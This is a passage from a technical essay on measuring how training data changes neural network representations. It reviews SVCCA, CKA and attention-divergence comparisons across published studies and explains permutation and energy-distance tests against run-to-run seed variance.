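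This shows that the nonlinear steps in an untrained network can't account for the whole gap. But we can't subtract 0.139 from 0.428 and attribute the remaining 0.289 to the reviews, because the ten untrained models had different random weights, while the mixed model and the specialist began with identical ones. Before training, that pair had a score of 1 in every layer and a gap of zero.

The control also doesn't account for the variation that training itself adds. The BERT runs that Ren and colleagues compared differed more in deeper layers, even though they were all trained on the same data. A second Books specialist, trained from the same initial weights on the same 10,000 reviews in a different order, would provide the missing seed baseline.

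### A shared start and unequal training

Giving the models the same initial weights removes one source of random variation, which makes an effect of the data easier to detect. But it also makes models look alike if they have not moved far from their starting point. The scores suggest that this happened. Here are the results for Books at three combinations of model width and training data, with the mixed model's loss on held-out reviews (lower is better):

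| Width | Training data | Loss | Embedding layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.05 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 10% | 4.01 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 100% | 2.44 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The last layers were most alike in the smallest model with the least data, which had the highest loss. This is probably because both that model and the specialist had learned little, not because the model stored the most information about books.

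This could also explain part of the high similarity in the embedding layer. A rare word's embedding has few chances to change much during training, so both models may still have nearly the vector they started with. As the training data grew from 10% to 200% of the standard amount, the full-size embedding score for Books fell from 0.92 to 0.77. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen suggest that the score fell because the mixed model's training data included a growing number of reviews that the specialist's did not. But longer training on more text would also have moved both models further from their shared starting point.

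The two models also had unequal amounts of training. With 128 reviews per update, a pass through the data took about 390 updates for the mixed model and 78 for a specialist. The researchers tracked similarity during training by comparing the models after equal numbers of passes, so the mixed model always had five times as many updates. They stopped training the final models based on the loss on held-out reviews, which doesn't equalize the number of updates either.

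The mixed model therefore trained on other kinds of review than the Books specialist did, on more reviews in total, and for more updates. A model trained on 50,000 book reviews would help separate the effect of the kind of review from that of the amount of training. If it differed from the 10,000-review Books specialist as much as the mixed model did, the amount of training would be enough to explain the difference. Another option would be to compare the Books and Clothing specialists, since both trained on the same number of reviews.

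### Are domain-specific words more alike, or just rarer?

The high last-layer scores for domain-specific words suggest that training on other reviews left the specialist vocabulary mostly intact, but they could also be partly due to small sample sizes. In the Books data, domain-specific words occurred 75 times on average, compared with 7,696 times for general words. Unrelated layers score higher by chance with fewer rows per direction kept, so the rarer words may have had a higher chance baseline.

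The way the researchers calculated these scores makes the problem worse. They used all the words to decide which directions to keep, then calculated the canonical correlations from only the rows for the chosen set of words, so the number of directions stayed the same however few words the set contained.

The embedding scores for Clothing look like an extreme case of this. At full width, domain-specific words scored 0.41 whether the models had trained on 10%, 50%, 100% or 200% of the standard data. Suppose the set contained 316 words, each with one fixed vector. After centring, these vectors would span at most 315 dimensions, and all 315 correlations would equal 1 whatever the models had learned. If the code then divided their sum by the layer's width, the scores would be:

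| Width | 315 divided by width | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 576 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 384 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The match is close, and the reported scores at these widths also stayed the same for all four amounts of data. The figure of 316 words is inferred from the scores, since the paper doesn't report how many words each set contained. If it is about right, these scores reflect the number of words and almost nothing about training.

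The last layer is harder to judge because a word's vector there depends on its context, so each occurrence can supply a different row. If SVCCA kept all 768 directions for both models, unrelated layers would score about 0.66 with 1,450 rows, the same as the Books models' score for domain-specific words. With 20,000 rows, they would score only about 0.17. But vectors for the same word resemble each other, so these 20,000 rows might contain much less independent information than 20,000 unrelated rows.

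Two patterns are consistent with a chance effect. Clothing, which seems to have the fewest domain-specific words, had the highest last-layer score for them, at 0.87. For Books, the last-layer score for these words rose from 0.44 to 0.66 as the width grew from 25% to 100%. A chance score would also rise with width, because wider layers usually keep more directions. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen instead attribute the rise to larger mixed models having room for each specialist's knowledge.

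They support this with examples of the models' predictions. At full width, both models filled a gap in a sentence about wireless equipment with words such as "router" and "connections", while their predictions for general words became less consistent. A few examples are weak evidence, though, and the paper doesn't show which explanation is right. One could test them by drawing a sample of general words that matches the domain-specific set in number of words and occurrences. If the general words still scored about 0.37, those numbers would not explain the difference.

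### Networks trained on different images

In a similar comparison, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes, and ten on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The ten networks trained on each dataset form 45 pairs, which provide a baseline for the similarity between networks that differ only in their random seed. They measured similarity with CKA, separately on each dataset's test images.

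Networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but different later layers. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so training, and not just the shared design, made the early layers similar. This is good evidence that early layers learn features useful for both sets of photographs. The evidence would be stronger with a second measure that is more sensitive than CKA to low-variance directions.

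The difference in later layers is harder to attribute to the photographs, because the datasets also have different numbers of classes. Kornblith and colleagues separately found that two CIFAR-10 networks shared only about ten dimensions in their 64-neuron second-to-last layer, the same as the number of classes. A network that must separate 100 classes probably needs more dimensions there, even if it sees the same photographs. Training one group of networks on CIFAR-100 images with their labels merged into ten broad classes would help separate the effect of the photographs from that of the number of classes.

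### Language models and small tasks

*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) is closer to the news-and-fiction question. It compares eight-layer BERT models, each trained on text in one language (English, French, German, Russian or Chinese). A second English model, trained on the same data with a different seed, serves as a seed baseline, and untrained models provide a lower reference. Each model processed the same sentences in its own language. One English model processed the original sentences, and the other processed paraphrases made by translating them into French and back.

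The CKA between models of different languages was much higher than for the untrained models, and the first few layers were again the most similar. After rotating one model's sentence vectors to fit the other's, the researchers could often find a sentence's translation by looking for the nearest vector. Across layers, the correlation between CKA and the accuracy of this search was over 0.9 for all four pairs of languages.

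The paraphrases make the baseline fairer, because the English models also process slightly different text. But a paraphrase is probably closer to the original than a Chinese translation, so a lower score between the English and Chinese models could come from the test sentences as well as the training data. The baseline also uses only one pair of English runs.

Smaller models take less compute to train, which makes repeated runs practical. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trains 48 models, with three seeds for each of 16 mathematical properties of permutations. Any two properties therefore give nine pairs of models to compare, but the study averages only the six pairs in which the seeds differ. This is a useful precaution because models with the same seed might share their initial weights and look alike for that reason. The results suggest that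 models trained on mathematically related properties have more similar representations.

The variety of the training data also affects how much a change of data matters. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, the CKA between models trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48 in one layer. When each model trained on two of the seven tasks, every pair of models with different task combinations scored above 0.84, close to the minimum of 0.89 for runs that differed only in seed. Some of these pairs shared a task, which would make them more alike. Still, large news and fiction collections both cover many subjects, so models trained on them may differ less than models trained on narrow datasets.

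### Networks trained with and without one class

Machine unlearning offers another way to study the effect of data. It means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been part of its training. The natural reference is a model retrained without those examples. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, removed one of the ten classes from CIFAR-10 and retrained an image network ten times without it. They then used CKA to compare the second-to-last layer of these networks with that of the original network and of networks altered by several unlearning methods:

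| Compared with the retrained networks | CKA on the removed class | CKA on the other classes | Accuracy on the removed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another retrained network | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0% |
| Original network | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.65% |
| SSD (unlearning) | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0% |
| SCRUB (unlearning) | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0% |
| Amnesiac (unlearning) | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0% |

The first two rows show the effect of including the class in training. On pictures of that class, the original network was clearly different from the retrained ones, whose reference range when compared with one another was 0.777 to 0.836. On pictures of the other nine classes, its score of 0.916 was just inside their range of 0.914 to 0.936. Someone who used only those nine classes as a probe set might conclude that the 5,000 extra training pictures made no difference.

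The reference range may be too narrow for networks trained entirely from scratch. Yong and colleagues started the CIFAR-10 networks from weights trained on CIFAR-100, so the retrained networks probably differ less than if each had started from its own random weights. The shared starting weights could also explain why the earlier layers of most of the networks, including the original, had similarities of about 0.9.

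The unlearned networks no longer recognized the removed class, but their activations were still outside the reference range. Yong and colleagues then trained the networks again on five pictures of that class. The seven retrained networks that relearned it took 44 to 48 passes through the pictures, while networks altered by SSD took 25 to 35. A network altered by Amnesiac never relearned the class, although it had the lowest CKA of the three methods in the table. A network's distance from the retrained networks is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it can relearn a class.

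SVCCA made the unlearned networks look closer to the retrained reference than CKA did, mainly because the baseline was lower. In the last two layers, two networks retrained on the same data were less similar under SVCCA than under CKA, which left a smaller gap between their similarity and that of the unlearned networks. This fits the BERT results of Ding and colleagues, in which a measure based on canonical correlations was especially sensitive to the seed. Yong and colleagues prefer CKA for this reason. But their SVCCA test used only one retrained network as its reference, so it can't show how often SVCCA would miss a difference that CKA detects.

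Both measures also miss a simple kind of leftover information. To prove that networks with identical outputs can differ internally, Yong and colleagues add a fixed vector z to the activations for every picture of the removed class. If the output layer multiplies activations h by a matrix W, and Wz = 0, then

W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh,

so the predictions don't change. But on pictures of the removed class alone, centring removes z, so SVCCA and CKA both give a score of 1. Including pictures of other classes in the same matrix would make the shift detectable, because z would then be present in only some of the rows.

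### The same data in a different order

Two models can also see the same examples in a different order. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same examples of all ten digits, in the same order.

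In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, their average CKA distance over two layers was 0.139, and they gave different answers for about 3% of test images. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the distance was still 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates. When the first two stages used upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, the distance was 0.162, so the effect doesn't depend on learning separate sets of digits.

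The different representations contained much the same information about the digits. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the activations with 500 labelled examples per digit, their accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points, so the order had a small effect on how easily a classifier could learn from the activations.

This experiment shows that later training on the same data doesn't necessarily remove an early difference. It doesn't show that the order of the digit groups caused the remaining difference, because the study reports no pairs that learned the groups in the same order but saw the individual images in a different order. Such a pair might also end up 0.139 apart. The 20 networks that learned 0 to 4 first could also serve as a comparison, but the distances between them would partly reflect their different initial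 weights.

There is some evidence that the order of training data leaves a trace in language models too. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tunes a model on one dataset and then another, then trains it to identify the stage at which it learned a given name. The model was right for 79.8% of names held out from this last step, compared with 50% for guessing. If a team trains a news model on politics before sport but trains a fiction model on shuffled text, the difference in order could therefore add to any internal difference between the models. Shuffling both collections in the same way would avoid this.

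## Comparisons of publicly released models

Training language models is expensive, so many researchers compare models that others have released. Developers usually release one run of each model (PolyPythias is an exception). Two released models rarely differ only in their training data, and may also differ in tokenizer, size, training objective and length of training. Such comparisons can show that models are more alike than expected by chance, but they seldom show what effect the training data had.

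### Why model families resemble themselves

Wu and colleagues compared ten models from four families: ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet. They compared activations using measures that included projection-weighted CCA, CKA, and SVCCA with the 99% variance rule. To compare attention between two layers, they matched each head in one layer with the most similar head in the other, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence among other measures. They also treated a layer's attention weights as an activation matrix, with one row per pair of words and one column per head, and applied SVCCA and CKA to this matrix.

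Models from the same family were more alike than models from different families, in both activations and attention. How similar different families appeared depended on the measure. For activations, SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA and CKA all showed some similarity between families, while a measure that paired single neurons showed little. For attention, the Jensen-Shannon measure showed more similarity than CKA. Wu and colleagues take this difference to mean that individual heads have counterparts in other families, although the full sets of heads differ. They may be right, but choosing the best match for every head raises the Jensen-Shannon score, and its scale isn't comparable to CKA's.

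Some of the similarity in attention between models of the same family follows from their design. GPT-2 has a causal mask, which stops its heads from attending to later words, and BERT doesn't. If a head in each model spread its attention evenly over all the words available to it, this difference alone would make their average divergence over a long sentence about 0.25, more than a third of the maximum. Attention was also similar across nearly all of GPT-2's layers, which attention sinks could explain.

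Wu and colleagues point out that models in one family usually share their training data, which could also explain their resemblance. To test this, they used CKA to compare models with random weights. The untrained GPT-2 models were still more similar to each other than to the untrained XLNet models, and the same was true of XLNet. Shared data is therefore not necessary for a family resemblance. A shared tokenizer may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues represent each word by its last token, so two words that end in the same token start with the same vector, and this happens for the same pairs of words in every model that uses that tokenizer.

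A transformer version of ELMo gives better evidence about the objective. Although most ELMo models are recurrent, it resembled them and GPT more than it resembled BERT or XLNet. The training data doesn't obviously explain why it was closer to GPT than to BERT, since ELMo was trained on news, GPT on books, and BERT on books and Wikipedia. The objective is a more obvious explanation, because ELMo and GPT predict the next word while BERT fills in missing ones. Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Voita and colleagues in which changing the objective altered representations more than changing the seed, as measured by projection-weighted CCA. The evidence therefore still supports the conclusion that the objective matters, but the study can't show how much the data matters.

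Newer models also tend to be more similar within families, for reasons that are hard to separate. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compares how 17 models represent 7,460 first names before any attention layer. The mean CKA was 0.694 within families and 0.544 between them, and the paper lists shared lineage, tokenizers, architecture and training data as possible causes. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters had the most similar representations of emotions, with a correlation of 0.919, despite their different data mixtures. But Meta made the smaller model partly by pruning the larger one, which may explain the similarity.

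### Two versions of Vicuna as a yardstick

Gao and colleagues compared the attention of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna on 148 English sentences of about ten words each. They averaged the heads, and their reference value was the divergence between two versions of Vicuna with 13 billion parameters (13B) and almost the same training recipe. They plot the divergences as curves and judge them against this reference:

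| Models compared | Same starting weights | Same size | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of Vicuna 13B | Yes | Yes | Used as the reference |
| 7B and 13B models of LLaMA, of Alpaca or of Vicuna | No | No | Above the reference |
| LLaMA and Alpaca, 7B or 13B | Yes | Yes | Not above |
| LLaMA and Vicuna, 7B | Yes | Yes | Not above |
| LLaMA and Vicuna, 13B | Yes | Yes | Above |

Gao and colleagues conclude that scaling changes attention a lot and that instruction tuning changes it little. But the 7B and 13B models come from separate training runs, while the models in every other pair share starting weights. The divergence between two 7B models trained from different seeds might also exceed the reference, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and seed. It also can't show how pretraining data affects attention, because both sizes of LLaMA were trained on the same corpus.

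The reference comes from a single pair of models, so it would be weak even if it included separate starts. Another pair from the same distribution would have a higher value half the time, and all three size comparisons would have higher values one time in four if they were independent. Using 148 sentences makes the value for these two Vicuna models more precise, but it doesn't show how much the value varies between pairs.

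Gao and colleagues had a second pair, the two versions of Vicuna 7B. They chose the 13B pair because its divergence was lower and less variable, which they say makes the comparison stricter. The lower limit makes it harder to show that instruction tuning has little effect, since the divergence must fall below that limit, but easier to show that scaling has a large effect.

*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Vicuna 13B stands out because it was trained on conversations, while Alpaca was trained on single instructions. However, Vicuna 7B was trained on the same 70,000 conversations and diverged less from its base model. In the 2023 results, Vicuna 13B's loss on the test sentences was also 0.044 higher than LLaMA's, about twice the increase for any of the other three tuned models. Something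 about the 13B fine-tuning run may therefore have caused the divergence.

The 2025 study used the same models and instructions as the 2023 study but replaced the reference pair with t-tests, and it reached a different conclusion. In the 2023 study, adding an instruction changed LLaMA's attention by more than the reference. The main text of the 2025 paper reports that LLaMA was not sensitive to instructions. However, its supplement gives t-values of 40.8 for the effect of instructions on LLaMA 7B and 40.6 for the effect of five random words. All the t-values for attention divergence lie between 34 and 48.

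The supplement doesn't state what value the tests compared the mean divergence with. If it was zero, such results are unsurprising, because a divergence can't be negative and almost any change makes it positive. The tests would then show only that the attention patterns weren't identical. Comparison with a reference pair, even a poor one, at least helps readers judge whether the difference is large.

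The comparisons show only that fine-tuning LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions changed the average attention of its heads no more than a small change in training recipe changed Vicuna's. Individual heads may have changed more, since averaging can cancel their differences.

### Thirty-six pairs of languages

The Goldfish models offer a much better-controlled comparison. Each model learned a single language, and all the models of a given size have the same architecture. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of them, which gives 36 pairs. Each of the nine has 125 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 megabytes of text, adjusted for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content. The training texts didn't overlap, and at most 0.1% of the lines sampled from the non-English corpora were in English.

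The models processed translations of the same sentences. As a control, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences of one model and left the other's in order. They measured similarity with CKA, not SVCCA, and built the rows of the activation matrices in three ways. These are the average last-layer scores on FLORES, a collection of translated sentences:

| Each row represents | Translations matched | Sentences shuffled |
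|---|---|---|
| A sentence, averaged over its tokens | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| A sentence, with more weight on later tokens | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A word, matched with its translation | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The matched score was higher than the shuffled score for every pair of languages at every layer. Zhou and colleagues shuffled each pair only once, whereas the calibration that Gröger and colleagues propose needs at least 200 shuffles. Even so, the gap is so large and consistent that chance is not a plausible explanation. Models can therefore develop similar representations without sharing text, vocabulary or starting weights.

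Shuffling gives the score expected by chance, but not the score for two models that differ only in random seed. Without a second run for each language, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.78 and a perfect score comes from changing the language. The tokenizers and test sentences could account for some of the gap, as could the training data.

One of their comparisons comes closer to a seed baseline. An English model trained on 1,000 megabytes was more similar to an English model trained on 100 megabytes than to a 100-megabyte model of any other language, and the other languages showed the same pattern. The two English models were also trained separately, so separate training can't explain the whole difference between languages. But the test used identical sentences for the two English models and translations for models of different languages, which may account for part of the difference.

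The CKA score also varied with the languages. It was 0.82 for English and German but only 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and its correlation with grammatical distance across the 36 pairs was −0.64. This relationship is plausible, but the pairs aren't independent. They come from nine models, each of which appears in eight pairs, so one unusual training run could shift almost a quarter of the data.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with five models from different research groups, each with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The average CKA was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. The English and Chinese models, which share an architecture, depth and width, scored 0.70. The English and Portuguese models scored 0.84 despite having different architectures and depths, which suggests that language mattered more than design. The Polish model had the lowest average, but it is also the narrowest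 and deepest of the five. With only one model per language, we can't tell whether its language, width or depth is responsible.

SVCCA would probably have given lower scores than CKA. Zhou and colleagues rotated the English Goldfish model's activations to fit the French model's as closely as possible. In layer 8, 93% of the remaining squared difference lay outside the French model's ten largest directions. The models therefore agreed best on the largest directions, which dominate CKA, whereas SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps.

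The similarity is not just a product of CKA, though. Zhou and colleagues replaced the German model's activations for one country with rotated activations for another country from the English model. In 85% of cases, this made the second country's capital a more likely answer. The figure was 98% when the new activations came from the German model itself, and about 50% for random activations. (The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but the measure counts any increase in probability.)

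The comparison closest to the news-and-fiction question is between two English models, Goldfish and Pythia-160M. They have the same width, depth and number of heads, but differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. Their CKA was above the shuffled score at every layer but dropped in the middle of the network. Without repeated runs, we can't attribute this drop to the data. PolyPythias could supply the seed baseline for Pythia, but a baseline for Goldfish would require training more models.

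### Layers and tokens that don't line up

When two models have different numbers of layers, researchers must decide which layers to compare. They often match layers by relative depth, pairing layer 6 of 12 with layer 12 of 24. This worked for BERT-base and BERT-large in Wu and colleagues' study, but XLNet's lower layers were most similar to BERT's higher ones. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, the best layer for emotion ranged from 25% to 58% of the way through the network across models.

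Training can shift the relative depth at which a model reaches a given stage, even within a family. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the 20 tokens a model favours at an intermediate layer with the 20 it favours near the end. In the Qwen3 and Gemma-2 families, larger models settled on their final tokens at a later relative depth. Three Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data in the same order, had almost equal overlaps three-quarters of the way through their layers (0.45, 0.47 and 0.44), so size alone doesn't explain the shift. If two models reach the same stage at different depths, matching their layers by relative depth makes them look less alike than they are.

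Each alternative has a drawback. Choosing the best-matching layers raises the score because some layers match by chance. Comparing only the last layers, as Zhou and colleagues did for the five larger models, leaves out most of the network. Gao and colleagues divided each model into four quarters. A quarter of LLaMA 7B has 256 heads (8 layers of 32), and a quarter of LLaMA 13B has 400 (10 layers of 40). Averaging all the heads in a quarter into a single distribution, as the 2025 study does across layers, can hide even large differences.

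When models have different tokenizers, one option is to use only text that every model treats as a single token, but this limits the probe set to common strings and makes it depend on which models are in the study. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), which compares 19 released models, adding one model with a mostly non-Latin vocabulary reduced the number of shared strings from 3,471 to 152. Models that share a tokenizer also look more alike by chance. In *TokenPrint*, unrelated prompts produced an average overlap of 0.090 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.052 for models with different ones.

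The other option is to merge tokens into larger units. For activations, the choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of models. Rescaling Zhou and colleagues' results so that the shuffled score is 0 and a perfect score is 1 gives 0.73 for the weighted sentences and 0.36 for words, with the same models and text.

Merging tokens into words can lower the divergence of attention but never raise it. If one head puts all its attention on "pinea" and another on "pples", their divergence is 0.693 over tokens and zero over words. A seed baseline computed over tokens would therefore be too high for a comparison over words, and could hide a real difference between the models. The baseline and the comparison have to use the same units, even when the baseline runs share a tokenizer and could be compared without merging.

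## How to test a data difference against run-to-run variance

To test whether training data changed a model's internals, we can train several models with different seeds on each dataset and measure the distance between every pair. If the data had an effect, models trained on different datasets should be further apart on average than models trained on the same one. We then have to check that the gap is larger than the choice of seeds alone would produce.

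### Subtracting the variation between runs

Here are invented distances at one layer between three news models and three fiction models. Each distance is one minus the mean squared canonical correlation.

| | News 2 | News 3 | Fiction 1 | Fiction 2 | Fiction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| News 2 | | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| News 3 | | | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
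| Fiction 1 | | | | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Fiction 2 | | | | | 0.22 |

The average distance is 0.15 between two news runs, 0.20 between two fiction runs, and 0.26 between a news run and a fiction run. The excess distance, T, is the average between conditions minus the mean of the averages within them:

T = 0.26 − (0.15 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.085

Statisticians call twice this quantity the energy distance. *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) explains the name by comparing the two groups to clouds of particles, with T as the interaction energy beyond what each cloud contains by itself. The within-condition averages leave out each run's distance from itself, because these zeros would make the runs look less variable than they are. *An Efficient and Distribution-Free Two-Sample Test Based on Energy Statistics* (2017) uses this version because it is unbiased.

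T has a simple meaning if the distance is a squared Euclidean one. Treat each run as a point. The news runs scatter around a mean point μ_N, and their average squared distance from it is σ_N². The fiction runs scatter around μ_F with σ_F². Because the runs are independent, their deviations from the means cancel on average when multiplied together, which leaves these expected squared distances:

- two news runs: 2σ_N²
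- two fiction runs: 2σ_F²
- a news run and a fiction run: ‖μ_N − μ_F‖² + σ_N² + σ_F²

Half the sum of the first two lines is σ_N² + σ_F². Subtracting this from the third line leaves ‖μ_N − μ_F‖², the squared distance between the average news model and the average fiction model. In the example, our estimate is 0.085. The estimate is noisy with few runs, and it would often be slightly negative if the data had no effect.

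### Which versions of SVCCA qualify

One minus the mean squared canonical correlation is a squared Euclidean distance if every layer keeps the same number of directions, k. Let the columns of U and W again contain the uncorrelated, length-1 directions kept from two layers. Then P = UUᵀ and Q = WWᵀ are tables with one row and one column per token, and

‖P − Q‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖Q‖² − 2‖UᵀW‖² = 2k − 2(ρ₁² + … + ρₖ²).

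Dividing ‖P − Q‖² by 2k gives one minus the mean squared correlation. Geometers call the square root of ½‖P − Q‖² the chordal distance, and *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (2014) lists it among several distances between subspaces. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* uses a similarity score of the required form, keeping ten directions from each layer and averaging the squared correlations.

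If the 99% variance rule keeps different numbers of directions for different layers, the results may no longer behave like distances between points. Suppose one layer keeps only a pattern x, another keeps x and y, and a third keeps x and z, all uncorrelated. If we divide by the smaller number of directions, the first layer is at distance 0 from both of the others, yet those two are 0.5 apart. No set of points could have these distances. Using ½‖P − Q‖² without dividing avoids the problem, though it also counts a difference in the number of directions as part of the distance. *Subspace Clustering of Subspaces* (2025) notes that this measure remains well defined when the numbers of directions differ.

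With the usual SVCCA distance, which averages unsquared correlations, the expected T isn't a squared distance even when k is fixed. Suppose each run keeps one direction. Half of the news runs keep x and half keep y, while half of the fiction runs keep (x + y)/√2 and half keep (x − y)/√2. Every news run has a correlation of 0.71 with every fiction run, so the average distance between conditions is 0.29. Two random runs from the same condition are equally likely to be at distance 0 or 1, so the average distance within a condition is 0.50. The expected T is therefore −0.21, but a squared distance can't be negative. With squared correlations, the expected T is exactly zero, because the average table P is the same for both conditions. Squaring the correlations therefore makes T easier to interpret.

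### Attention divergence and head matching

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also has the right form, that of a squared distance. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2008) proves that probability distributions can be represented as points, possibly in infinitely many dimensions, so that the divergence between two distributions equals the squared distance between their points. Averaging over heads, positions and inputs keeps this form if head 5 in one run is always compared with head 5 in the other, because a sum of squared distances is a squared distance in a larger space. Pairing heads by number suits models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, but models trained from separate random weights need head matching.

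Head matching makes the runs more comparable but breaks the derivation, because each pair of runs gets its own matching. Here is an invented layer with two heads and a text of four tokens. Half of the runs in each condition are of type A and half are of type B:

| Type of run | One head's attention | The other head's attention |
|---|---|---|
| News, A | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| News, B | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
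| Fiction, A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Fiction, B | 0.25, 0.5, 0, 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0.5, 0.25 |

After one-to-one matching, the divergence is 0.347 between the two types of news run, 0.216 between the two types of fiction run, and 0.108 between any news run and any fiction run. Two runs from the same condition are of different types half the time, so the average divergence is 0.173 within news and 0.108 within fiction. The expected T is −0.033, even though the conditions clearly differ.

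One remedy is to train an extra run as a reference, match every other run's heads to it once, and compare heads that were matched to the same reference head. The comparison should exclude the reference run. Averaging the heads before comparing also restores the squared form, but it can hide differences between individual heads.

### Shuffling the labels of the runs

If news and fiction produced the same distribution of runs, any other division of the six runs into two groups of three would be as likely as the real one to give a large T. *Testing for the Equality of two Distributions on High Dimensional Object Spaces* (2017) uses this reasoning to justify permutation tests for energy statistics. The test recomputes T for every possible division, and the p-value is the share of divisions, including the real one, with a T at least as large as the real one. The test is valid even for distances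 that aren't squared Euclidean, as long as we calculate them by the same rule for every pair. Shuffling the rows of an activation matrix is a different test, which checks whether two layers are related at all.

There are 20 ways to choose three of the six runs, but swapping the two groups doesn't change T, so there are only ten different divisions. In the example, T is 0.085 for the real division and between −0.021 and 0.002 for the other nine. The p-value is therefore 1/10, which is the smallest possible with ten divisions, however far the fiction runs are from the news runs.

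| Runs per condition | Different divisions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

Four runs per condition are thus the minimum for a p-value below 0.05, and even then the real division must give the largest T of all 35. With five, the p-value can be below 0.05 even if noise gives a few other divisions a larger T. Training this many large models takes a lot of compute. Sellam and colleagues report that each of their BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, so five runs per condition, or ten in total, would take about 45 days on the same hardware.

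Existing collections of training runs can supply one of the two groups. Besides their own runs, van der Wal and colleagues mention ten public GPT-2 runs and ten unreleased runs of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With ten existing runs and three new ones, there are 286 ways to divide the runs into groups of those sizes, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0035. The new runs would have to copy the original training procedure exactly, or the test could detect a difference in procedure rather than data.

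### Fifteen distances from six runs

The nine distances between conditions and the six within them aren't independent, so an ordinary t-test on all fifteen is wrong. Each run appears in five of the distances, so if the seed made Fiction 3 unusual, all five of its distances would change together. In the example, the t-test gives a t-value of 6.9 and a p-value of about 0.00001, which is one ten-thousandth of the smallest p-value the permutation test can give.

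Suppose each distance is the sum of two contributions, one from each run, and the contributions vary independently with variance v. With ten runs, the average over all 45 pairs is twice the average of the ten contributions, so its variance is 4v/10 = 0.4v. Treating the pairs as independent would give 2v/45, or about 0.044v. The true variance is nine times as large, so a confidence interval that assumes independence would be only a third as wide as it should be.

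We can also recalculate T with each run left out in turn. This doesn't lower the p-value, but it shows whether a single run, such as a failed fiction run, caused the whole difference. In the example, T stays between 0.080 and 0.090 whichever run we leave out, so no single run is responsible for the result.

### Runs that share a seed

We can also pair the runs by giving News 1 and Fiction 1 the same initial weights, News 2 and Fiction 2 another set, and so on. Pairing helps most with scores computed on a single model, such as accuracy, because subtracting one model's score from the other's partly cancels the seed's effect.

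Sellam and colleagues, for example, measured the correlation between a model's gender associations for various occupations and US employment statistics. Across their BERT runs, the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. They then trained each run further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, and the range became 0.0 to 0.4. The ranges overlap, but the correlation fell for most runs, and the average dropped from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

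Pairing needs more care for distances between models. If a news run and a fiction run share their initial weights, their deviations from the means may be positively correlated. A covariance of c reduces their expected squared distance by 2c, which makes the effect of the data look smaller. We can avoid this by averaging the distance between conditions only over pairs with different seeds.

Since the runs come in pairs, the permutation test must also change so that we only swap the two labels within each pair. With n pairs, this gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct divisions, so five pairs allow 16 and the smallest possible p-value is 1/16. Mutlu used five pairs to test whether a different activation function reduced the lasting effect of training order. The effect was smaller in all five, but the Wilcoxon test, which also relies on swapping within pairs, could not give a p-value below 0.0625. A p-value below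 0.05 requires at least six pairs, compared with four unpaired runs per condition. Separate seeds are therefore usually better for comparing distances when training from scratch.

### Resampling both runs and inputs

The permutation test treats the probe set as fixed. A significant result therefore shows that the runs differ on those texts, and another sample of texts might give a different T.

Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both sources of uncertainty. It resamples the seeds and test examples with replacement, then recalculates the difference between the training procedures. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of results with the wrong sign. The method draws the same seeds for both groups if the runs are paired, and draws them separately otherwise.

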